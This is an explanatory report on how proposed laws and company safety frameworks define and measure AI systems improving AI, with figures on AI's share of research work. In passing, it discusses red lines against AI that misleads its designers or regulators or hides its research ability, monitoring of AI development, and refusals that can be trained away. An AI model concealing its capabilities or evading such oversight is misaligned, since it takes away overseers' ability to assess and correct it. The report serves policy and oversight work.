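# How Proposed AI Restrictions Define Prohibited AI Research and Self-Improvement

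## What it means for AI to improve AI, and the parts of a rule against it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models to help build the next ones. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed rules against some or all of that practice. Scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing in March 2024 and signed a statement of red lines, one of which concerns systems that improve themselves. Later that year, ControlAI, a campaign group, published a plan called *A Narrow Path*, which includes a rule against AIs improving AIs. A UK bill, several US bills and a draft treaty contain overlapping restrictions. None of these proposals is law, and their wording of the ban differs considerably.

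The proposed restrictions all respond to a worry about *recursive self-improvement*, a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. Progress might become too fast for people to supervise. In *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much AI development it has handed to its Claude models, Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

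To forbid a feedback loop, a law has to specify something that people or machines do in a laboratory, so the wordings are easier to judge once you know what that work involves.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its development begins with ideas for changing the previous model, such as a different network design or a new mix of training text. Researchers try these ideas on small models first, because a full-sized training run uses an enormous amount of computing power. Engineers write the code for the experiments and the full run, while other staff collect and filter the data. During training, a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Throughout the process, staff test what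 the model can do and where it fails, and researchers use the results to develop new ideas. *AI research and development* covers all of this work, along with the design of specialised hardware.

AI now does part of every step, but very unevenly, and it does the most in coding. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also given a looser estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Lines of code are a crude measure of productivity. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly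 overstates the real productivity gain.

Training runs need constant attention, and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools) now do some of this work too. In one case from Anthropic's account, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.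 The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold speedup does not represent a gain in real training speed.

For data and evaluation, developers usually have models write practice problems and grade answers. Some of the evidence about AI's share of the work also relies on grading by models. Anthropic reports that Claude, as judged by another instance of Claude, succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

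Coming up with ideas is the part of AI research that still depends most on people. But Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

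A second test supports the same conclusion. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. In April 2026, a Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. At 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models can usefully help with research judgement but are still some way from replacing it.

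### Three things people call self-improvement

The plainest meaning is *self-modification*, in which a running system changes itself. Models in ordinary use do not do this, since conversations with users leave their weights fixed. A system could retrain its own weights if somebody gave it access to them and to enough computing power. It could also rewrite the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, tools and stored notes, which would take less computing power. A coding agent that edits its own instructions after each failure, and fails less often as a result, has improved itself in the normal sense of the words, without a training run and perhaps without any effect on the wider state of AI.

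*Successor-building* is different because the model doing the work does not change. Anthropic assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures (unwanted behaviour) in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its later training. Read literally, a ban on systems that "improve themselves" would not cover this work, even though one AI was working to improve a more capable one. The work was also done for safety, and a rule against AI research may or may not treat work with that purpose differently.

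In a *closed loop*, AI systems do all the work of developing each new generation of AI, without needing people. Even careful definitions of "recursive self-improvement" differ. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop oversight for such systems, uses it for a process in which a system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This definition combines self-modification with a compounding loop, but does not exclude human involvement.

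Laws based on these two definitions would cover different cases. A model that could build its successor unaided, but whose developer never let it try, would meet Anthropic's definition, which depends on capability. It would not meet the Institute's, because nothing has compounded. An agent that repeatedly upgraded its own code and became much more capable each time, while an engineer set every goal, would meet only the Institute's definition.

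Improvement can also compound long before AI development runs without people. Anthropic thinks the most likely of the futures it describes is one where AI development is "substantially automated" but humans still set directions and judge results. Each model speeds up work on the next, but the slowest human step limits the overall pace. Anthropic has already reached that limit in code review, where people could not keep up with the amount of code Claude produced.

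### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most direct figure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, puts the share in March at 1%. It adds that by August AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

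The 26% refers to work that AI "led", which is level 4 on a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The paper splits AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. (O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks.) Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the task under close direction, and a person combines the results. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output.

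Anthropic produced the estimate with ratings from its own models, and Epoch AI calls its scale "quite subjective", so the exact number deserves some caution. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is harder to explain by loose grading, unless the grading changed over that period.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

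None of this measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on that question at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, according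 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

No AI system yet builds its successor without human direction, but AI that helps people build one probably already speeds up AI development. A ban that applied only to full automation would not affect this speedup, while a ban on any AI contribution would stop most of the work now going on at Anthropic.

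### The parts of a prohibition

A drafter has to decide what activity the rule forbids, how much of it is forbidden, whether permission makes the activity lawful, what state of mind the offender must have had, and whom the rule binds. The italicised clauses below are invented examples, one for each choice.

A rule against AI improving AI can prohibit a capability, an activity, or an outcome. A *capability clause* covers what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it, such as *No person shall possess an AI system able to develop a more capable one.* An *activity clause* covers the work, whatever its result, such as *No person shall use an AI system to design or train another.* An *outcome clause* covers only the product, such as *No person shall create an AI system that outperforms people across most tasks.* This last example roughly describes artificial superintelligence, which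 each bill defines in its own way.

A laboratory can break one of these clauses while complying with the others. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 falls under the activity clause, but it is little evidence of whether the outcome clause was broken. The outcome clause would not prohibit even a decade of automated research if it stopped just short of the prohibited outcome. The capability clause could make a model unlawful while it sat unused on a server, but somebody would first have to test the model to establish what it could do.

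Few drafters want to outlaw every contribution by AI, so they add words of degree, as in *No person shall use an AI system to carry out a substantial part of AI research and development.* This wording would allow an engineer to let a model finish a line of code, but AI's share of the work depends on what is counted. In mid-2026, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that share as over 80% if it counted merged code, over 90% if it counted work in which AI collaborated, 26% if it counted only work AI led, or zero if it counted only work AI did autonomously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up to its September report, tracks other quantities, including the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour. If a statute says "substantial" without naming a measure, a regulator or court will have to choose one.

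"Material" is close in meaning to "substantial", but it suggests consequence rather than quantity. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. That is a substantial amount of labour, though it was maintenance. The single debugging flag that Claude found was a tiny change, but it got tens of thousands of training jobs running again, and one could call it material for that reason alone.

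Many of the proposals also exempt work that a responsible person has approved in advance. The scope of this exemption depends on whether "work" means a whole project or each experiment within it. In the study of weak models supervising strong ones, people had approved the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The study would be lawful if the rule required approval only for the project, but not if it required approval for each experiment.

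Requiring human approval for each action an AI takes soon becomes impractical. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, KSL reports, and screened every action before the agent carried it out, making more than a billion decisions that month. No staff of human approvers could read that many requests. A rule therefore has to require approval for larger units of work, and the larger the unit, the more the AI decides within it. Approvers can also sign off on requests without reviewing them, which is a separate problem.

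The fault element is the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove, as in *A person who knowingly or recklessly breaches this section commits an offence.* Roughly speaking, a person is reckless if they see a risk and unreasonably take it. The choice of fault element matters most for capability clauses. If the offence requires knowledge, a developer that never tests whether its model can do AI research can plead ignorance, which gives companies a reason not to test. Adding recklessness helps, because a developer that suspects its model has the capability and avoids testing for it has seen the risk. Strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, removes the incentive to stay ignorant but punishes a careful developer whose honest tests missed something.

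Lastly, the rule must say whom it covers and where, for example, *This section applies to any person who trains an AI model in this country or offers one for use here.* An AI system cannot stand trial, so even a rule phrased as a limit on machines must place a duty on the people who build, run or fund them. Deciding where the rule applies is difficult because the researchers, the computers and the customers may be in three different countries. A treaty binds states, which must then pass their own laws, while a signed statement is not legally binding.

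How much this matters depends on what other countries do. Anthropic argues that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped, and it notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The company has a commercial interest in not stopping alone, but its point about concealment still holds. Concealment is a particular problem for activity clauses, since the forbidden activity may consist only of software running in a data centre.

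### The texts

| Text | Origin | Legal status | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red-lines statement | Scientists from China and Western countries, March 2024 | Statement, not binding | Systems able to improve themselves without human approval |
| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI, 2024 | Policy plan, not legislation | AI systems that improve AI systems |
| UK bill | Written for the UK Parliament | Bill, not enacted | Automated AI research in which the AI has "material autonomy" |
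| US bills | Written for US legislatures | Bills, not enacted | Self-improving AI and superintelligence, as each bill defines them |
| Draft treaty | Written for adoption by states | Draft, not in force | Research leading towards superintelligence, by people as well as machines |

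## Bans on systems able to improve themselves

The earliest of these texts is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed at a two-day meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series between Chinese and Western scientists, and included governance specialists and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The statement lists five red lines. Under the first, no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) by FAR.AI, the research organisation whose project hosted the meeting. The statement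 has no legal force, but later campaigners borrowed from it, and its first red line is a clear example of a capability clause.

### "Able to", "improve" and "itself"

Of the five red lines, the one on power-seeking concerns conduct, requiring that no system "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is "able to" do. The contrast suggests that the signatories chose the words deliberately, although scientists drew up the list at a short meeting and it should not be read as closely as a statute. Read literally, the self-improvement line rules out a system that could improve itself, even if it never tries. FAR.AI paraphrases the demand as a ban on developing systems that can autonomously replicate or improve, which also makes clear that developers would have to obey it.

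A ban on systems able to improve themselves can be read in two ways, because ability could depend on the developer's access controls or on the model's skill. A language model by itself only produces text. To retrain its own weights, it needs access to the files that hold them, a training program and a large number of processors. One could call today's models unable to improve themselves because hardly anyone gives them these resources, or able because they have a fair amount of the skill needed to use them.

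The clause does not specify how much a system must improve, or in what way. A model that rewrites its own software to run at half the cost has improved itself without becoming more intelligent. Game-playing programs have long learned by playing against themselves, and a translation service might retrain every night on its users' corrections. Both improve themselves in the ordinary sense, and the clause applies to every AI system, however small. IDAIS proposes a threshold of computing power or capability only for registering models and training runs with governments. A defender of the clause would answer that a person set up the nightly retraining and so approved it. That probably exempts the translation service, but only through the approval condition, since "improve" is broad enough to cover it.

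The word "itself" alone would not cover a system that builds its successor, but the signatories extended the clause to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Because "similar" abilities are enough, the clause also covers some work that improves nothing. For example, developers often train a smaller, cheaper model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. A system that could do this alone, and produce a smaller model about as good as itself, would fall under the clause.

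Much of AI research and development still falls outside the extended clause. When Claude made training code run 52 times faster in Anthropic's test, it neither changed itself nor created a new system. The same is true of an AI that designs a chip, filters data or writes practice problems for another model. Sonnet 5's repairs to Opus 4.8 come closer, but "creating" describes them poorly because Opus 4.8 already existed. A laboratory could give each job to a different specialised system, none of which could produce a new model alone, and still have a closed loop. The signatories left open whether those systems together count as one "AI system".

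Under IDAIS's statement on AI red lines, developers must convincingly show that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeats this requirement and specifies that developers must convince domestic authorities. The requirement matters for a ban based on capability because tests can prove that a model is able to do something, but testers who find no such ability may simply not have tried hard enough. If doubt counts against the developer, a model that probably cannot improve itself may still be unlawful. The fifth red line forbids systems able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other four. A model that could reliably hide its research skill would break that rule, but someone would have to detect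 the concealment before the rule could be enforced.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 a much larger group took up the idea at the United Nations General Assembly with the letter *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures have signed. The letter urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It mentions engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment among the dangers, but it does not name any specific red lines, including on self-improvement.

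The frequently asked questions on the campaign's website, titled *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* in its French version, give several examples of red lines, including a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". But the organisers write that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions, and that the answers may not capture every signatory's views. Signing the letter therefore did not commit Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to a ban on self-improvement, which would be hard to reconcile with his company's plan for an automated AI researcher.

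The organisers credit the example to a consensus of Chinese and US scientists, evidently the one reached in Beijing, but they changed the wording. They named development and deployment as the forbidden acts, which puts the duty on the developer, and added the word "significantly". Most importantly, they dropped the extension to new systems. Read literally, the example covers a model that upgrades itself but not one that builds a better model, unless "replicating" is read to include building a superior successor. Laboratories today mostly use AI to help build other models, so the example leaves out the current practice closest to the one that worries people.

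The example also seems inconsistent with the campaign's definition of a red line, "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", because it permits self-improvement that a person has authorised. The wording may not be final. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from a workshop run by one of the campaign's two managing organisations, lists loss of control among seven areas for red lines. The report cautions that its specific lines do not represent full consensus among the participants.

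### The Sherman amendment

In June 2026, the California Democrat Brad Sherman proposed an amendment to the annual US defence bill that mentions recursive self-improvement. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) would expand a term in the bill to include "an artificial intelligence process that may possess" certain features. These include the capability to threaten the continuity of government and "indicator properties" of self-awareness, shutdown avoidance and ambition. The amendment lists "recursively self-improving AI" under ambition, alongside misalignment, hacking and deception.

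The amendment widens a definition, which it identifies only by page and line, and does not ban anything. The term is probably "covered AI vulnerability", the last definition in a section that would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI faults. Under the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, staff would promptly report each vulnerability to a designated official, who would decide whether the response should be local, from the programme concerned or from the whole department. If the whole department had to respond, it would need a plan to correct the fault and would have to confirm that it had carried out any fixes before it continued using the system. If this is the right term, Sherman was proposing a duty to report AI that might be self-improving, and only within the Department of Defense.

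He did not get a vote on it. The House Rules Committee's page tracking the bill, *H.R. 8800* (2026), lists the proposal as amendment 1048 and still marks it "Submitted", whereas amendments cleared for debate are marked "Made in Order". The committee's summary of the proposal does not mention self-improvement. The lack of a vote is poor evidence of what members thought of the idea, because the committee cleared more than 300 amendments and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026), from Jacobs' office, confirms that the House passed the bill on 22 July with the reporting programme in it. The Senate had not passed the bill at that point, and Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) describes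 it as stuck there.

Sherman's wording is looser than either of the others. A process qualifies if it "may possess" a property that indicates ambition, but the amendment does not define an indicator property or explain how self-improvement would indicate ambition. Almost any coding agent might qualify. This breadth is tolerable in a reporting duty, where a false alarm leads to some paperwork, but it would make a criminal prohibition unworkable.

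### Why forbid an ability

The main advantage of a capability clause is that it applies before anyone uses the system. A rule against automated AI research applies only once the research starts, when the model already exists and the work may go quickly. Anthropic's agents worked for 800 cumulative hours on their safety problem, and a company with enough processors can run many such agents in parallel, so it might finish a forbidden project before an inspector heard about it.

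The other strong reason for a capability clause is the risk of theft. Suppose a developer builds a model that could do AI research unaided but obeys a rule against the activity by keeping the model off that work. If somebody then steals or leaks the weights, the new holders can put the model to any use, and the developer's restraint no longer protects anyone. A thief may well ignore a capability clause, but the clause would also have forbidden the developer to hold the model, so a developer who complied would have had no such model to steal.

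An activity clause also assumes that a person directs the activity. The scientists in Beijing were worried about losing control of AI systems, and a rule about how people use their tools would be hard to apply to a system that began to improve itself without instructions. Prosecutors could perhaps charge the developer with negligence, but only after the system had begun to improve itself. A rule against building a system with that ability applies whether or not anyone instructs the system to use it.

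Enforcement might also be simpler under a capability clause. The regulator would test each new model, perhaps again after major updates, and there are few enough frontier models for this to be realistic. To enforce a ban on an activity, a regulator would have to look for forbidden research in very large sets of records. Anthropic, for example, screened more than a billion agent decisions in one month.

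### Why ability is hard to pin down

All of these advantages assume that testers can determine what a model is able to do, but some of its abilities may not show up in a given test. The same weights may fail at a task in a chat window and succeed with a code editor, a way to run experiments, a better prompt and a week of computing time. Searching for the best combination is called elicitation, and testers can never be sure they have finished. A model might become able to improve itself months after its release because someone unconnected to the developer wrote better software around it. The developer would then be in breach without having changed anything, and if it had published the weights, it could not withdraw them.

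Much of the ability to improve AI is general programming ability. When Claude found the debugging flag that was crashing training jobs, it used skills that would have worked equally well on a bank's payment system. Making code run faster is useful to everyone who writes software. A developer cannot remove these skills and still sell a good coding assistant. The developer could train the model to refuse AI research, but the model would still have the ability, and anyone who holds the weights can usually train the refusal away.

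A clause could in principle target research judgement and leave programming alone. Programming is only part of AI research, and Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggested that the models are noticeably weaker at deciding what to try. However, good judgement about experiments is also valuable in chemistry and medicine, and developers are trying hard to improve it, so the separation may not last.

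The problem has grown worse since the scientists met in March 2024, when a ban on systems able to improve AI would have covered little or nothing in use. They asked for ways to test the red lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. Even in early 2025, Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Models in everyday use now do large parts of the work of improving AI, and a legislature that copied the Beijing wording today would have to decide whether those models are lawful.

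### Banning too much or nothing

That decision depends on how a court reads the three words in the Beijing clause.

| Word | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| "able to" | With the tools and permissions it has now | With any tools, prompts and computing power that a skilled user could add |
| "improve" | Become much better at AI research, repeatedly | Become better, faster or cheaper at anything |
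| "itself" | Its own weights | Also its instructions, tools and notes, and any successor |

Under the wide readings, the clause forbids most coding agents now on sale. It would cover any agent able to improve its own standing instructions, and any model that can edit a text file sensibly can do this. The approval condition would not exempt these products, because the clause concerns what an agent could do without approval, regardless of what its owner has approved.

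Under the narrow readings, the clause bans no system that anyone is known to have built. Anthropic reported that AI did none of its research and development fully autonomously in August 2026. If a model counts as able to improve itself only when its current permissions allow it to, a developer can make any model comply by denying it access to its own weights.

Combining the readings looks more promising, but it gives up the best argument for the clause, which is that it protects against theft. If "itself" includes successors but "able to" refers to current permissions, a model running inside a laboratory with free use of the training cluster might be unlawful, while the same model would be lawful as a public chatbot. That distinction is sensible enough, but a thief can grant a stolen model whatever permissions the developer withheld. To protect against theft, the clause must count what the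 model could do if someone else controlled it, and it then begins to cover ordinary products again.

The word "significantly" in the Global Call's example would exclude the translation service whose nightly retraining makes it very slightly better. But it limits only the size of the improvement, which leaves much of the difficulty unresolved. An agent whose edits to its own instructions double its success rate has improved significantly by any normal standard, yet it is still an ordinary product. Meanwhile, a real feedback loop might consist of steps too small to count as significant. A system that became 1% better in each round of self-improvement would be twice as good after 70 rounds. Applying the test to each round would exclude this system, while applying it to the total would require the law to specify a period. "Significantly" also leaves open what to measure, just as "substantial"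 does.

A drafter could replace the adverb with a number, as in this invented clause: *No person shall possess an AI system that can, without human help, within 30 days and with a stated amount of computing power, train a model that outperforms it on a named set of tests.* A court could apply this clause, though it would probably forbid no model in use today. That doesn't make the clause useless, because it would apply once a system reached the threshold.

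A developer can learn whether a model has reached the prohibited level of ability only by building it. If it has, the developer already possesses a prohibited system that could be stolen. Legislators would therefore have to set the limit below the level of ability they fear. How far below depends on how much ability can rise from one model to the next, and recent figures are worrying, with the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rising from 1% to 26% in five months. If the margin were wide enough for jumps of that size, the ban might well cover coding assistants again.

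Two thresholds would probably work better than one. Sherman's amendment was loosely drafted, but a duty to report is reasonable at a low threshold, where false alarms are common and do little harm. Legislators could reserve the ban for a higher threshold and use the reports to track how quickly models were approaching it. Both thresholds would need a test of research ability that gives the same result whichever laboratory runs it.

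## How ability at AI research is measured for a legal threshold

No legal test of a model's ability at AI research exists yet, but a legislature could start from thresholds that AI companies have already written. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a safety framework, a document in which a company names the levels of ability it considers dangerous and the precautions it will take at each. All three frameworks include thresholds for ability at AI research. The companies wrote these thresholds to govern their own precautions, so a company doesn't break the law when its model crosses one.

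Legislators could choose between three kinds of test. A *substitution test* measures whether AI could replace human researchers. A *task test* gives a model a fixed set of problems and scores the answers. A *progress test* compares how fast a company's models are improving with how fast they improved before AI did much of the research.

### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed. It appears in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is a substitution test, met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.

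The other is a progress test, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate. The normal rate is the higher of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

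Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to tighter security and closer monitoring. The company plans to log all critical AI development, have AI systems search the logs for threats, test Claude systematically for harmful tendencies, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It does not have to stop work, but it has promised to delay development if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its rivals at that level have stronger safeguards. The most demanding precautions, including security against hackers working for well-resourced states, are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

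Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, treats the progress test and the substitution test as separate levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and this has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean every team or just one, and an AI might replace a small group that filters data years before it could replace the group that designs new models.

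At either level, Google recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and the standard is stricter for automation. Google also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. Automating AI research is one of its examples of high-risk internal use, so the company has in effect set itself an approval condition. But it exempts "further development" from the safety case, so it can keep training the model without one.

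OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

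OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a ban, though OpenAI can end the halt itself by writing the specification.

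The European Union has no numerical threshold for research ability. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code treats AI that autonomously creates or improves AI models as one source of a broader danger, loss of control. Developers who sign the code define their own measurable risk tiers and agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly with the code in mind, has a tier for loss of control but no separate one for self-improvement.

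| Threshold | Kind of test | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | Substitution | Security research, logging, alignment tests, outside review |
| Anthropic, "dramatic acceleration" | Progress | The same |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Progress | Stronger security; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | Substitution | The same, with stricter security |
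| OpenAI, High | Substitution (of an assistant) | No release until OpenAI has reduced the risks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Substitution or progress | Safeguards during development as well |
| EU code of practice | Left to each developer | Proceed only if the developer judges the risk acceptable |

None of these thresholds depends on a task test alone. Anthropic came closest in its first policy, which included a benchmark of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early, and instead required a broader argument that its models were well short of the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out its research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

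### Why the tests disagree

Suppose coding takes 40% of a research team's time and an AI makes it ten times faster. For work that used to take 100 hours, the 40 hours of coding shrink to 4 and the other 60 are unchanged. The team now needs 64 hours, so it works about 1.56 times as fast (100/64). If coding took no time at all, the team would still need 60 hours and would work only about 1.67 times as fast (100/60).

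AI progress speeds up by even less, for two reasons given in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers who work 1.56 times as fast find improvements only 1.25 times as fast. Second, models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster coding does not provide. If half of past progress came from computing power and half from algorithms, the overall pace rises to the average of 1 and 1.25, or about 1.13 times its previous rate.

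A task test would therefore show a tenfold gain where a progress test showed 13%. The real effect could be larger, because a team that could write code faster would run experiments it previously had no time to write. It could also be smaller if the extra code needed a lot of checking.

The same reasoning shows how much AI help it takes to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while computing power still only triples, a company needs a 27-fold gain from algorithms, or three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). In Cotra's model, researchers would have to work about nine times as fast. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times,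 with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally estimate the gain from internal models at about 12 times.

A statute that referred to AI "doubling the speed of AI research" could mean a modest improvement in coding tools or a transformation of the whole laboratory. Anthropic's policy was similarly ambiguous. Its February 2026 version described two years of progress compressed into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant aggregate progress. The UK bill's test of "material" improvement raises the same question of what to measure.

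Anthropic changed the definition again in July. Under the new version, the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady, because a steady pace is no sign of a runaway loop. This holds even if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, which would make AI responsible for half of all progress. This is reasonable for a company trying to detect recursive self-improvement, but legislators worried mainly about people losing track of how AI gets built would want the law to cover that case. In explaining the change, Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It had rewritten the definition three times in six months, much faster than a parliament could amend a statute.

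### What recent tests found

Epoch AI has tried something close to a substitution test on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that the group does regularly, from graphic design to planning research projects. A model has to gather the context and use the tools that an employee would, and Epoch judges the result by the standard it applies to people. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

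In the next round, which included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In Epoch's hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

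Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a legal limit based on that index would treat them alike. A limit based on performance on Epoch's office work might separate them. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which casts some doubt on evidence that relies on models as graders, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development.

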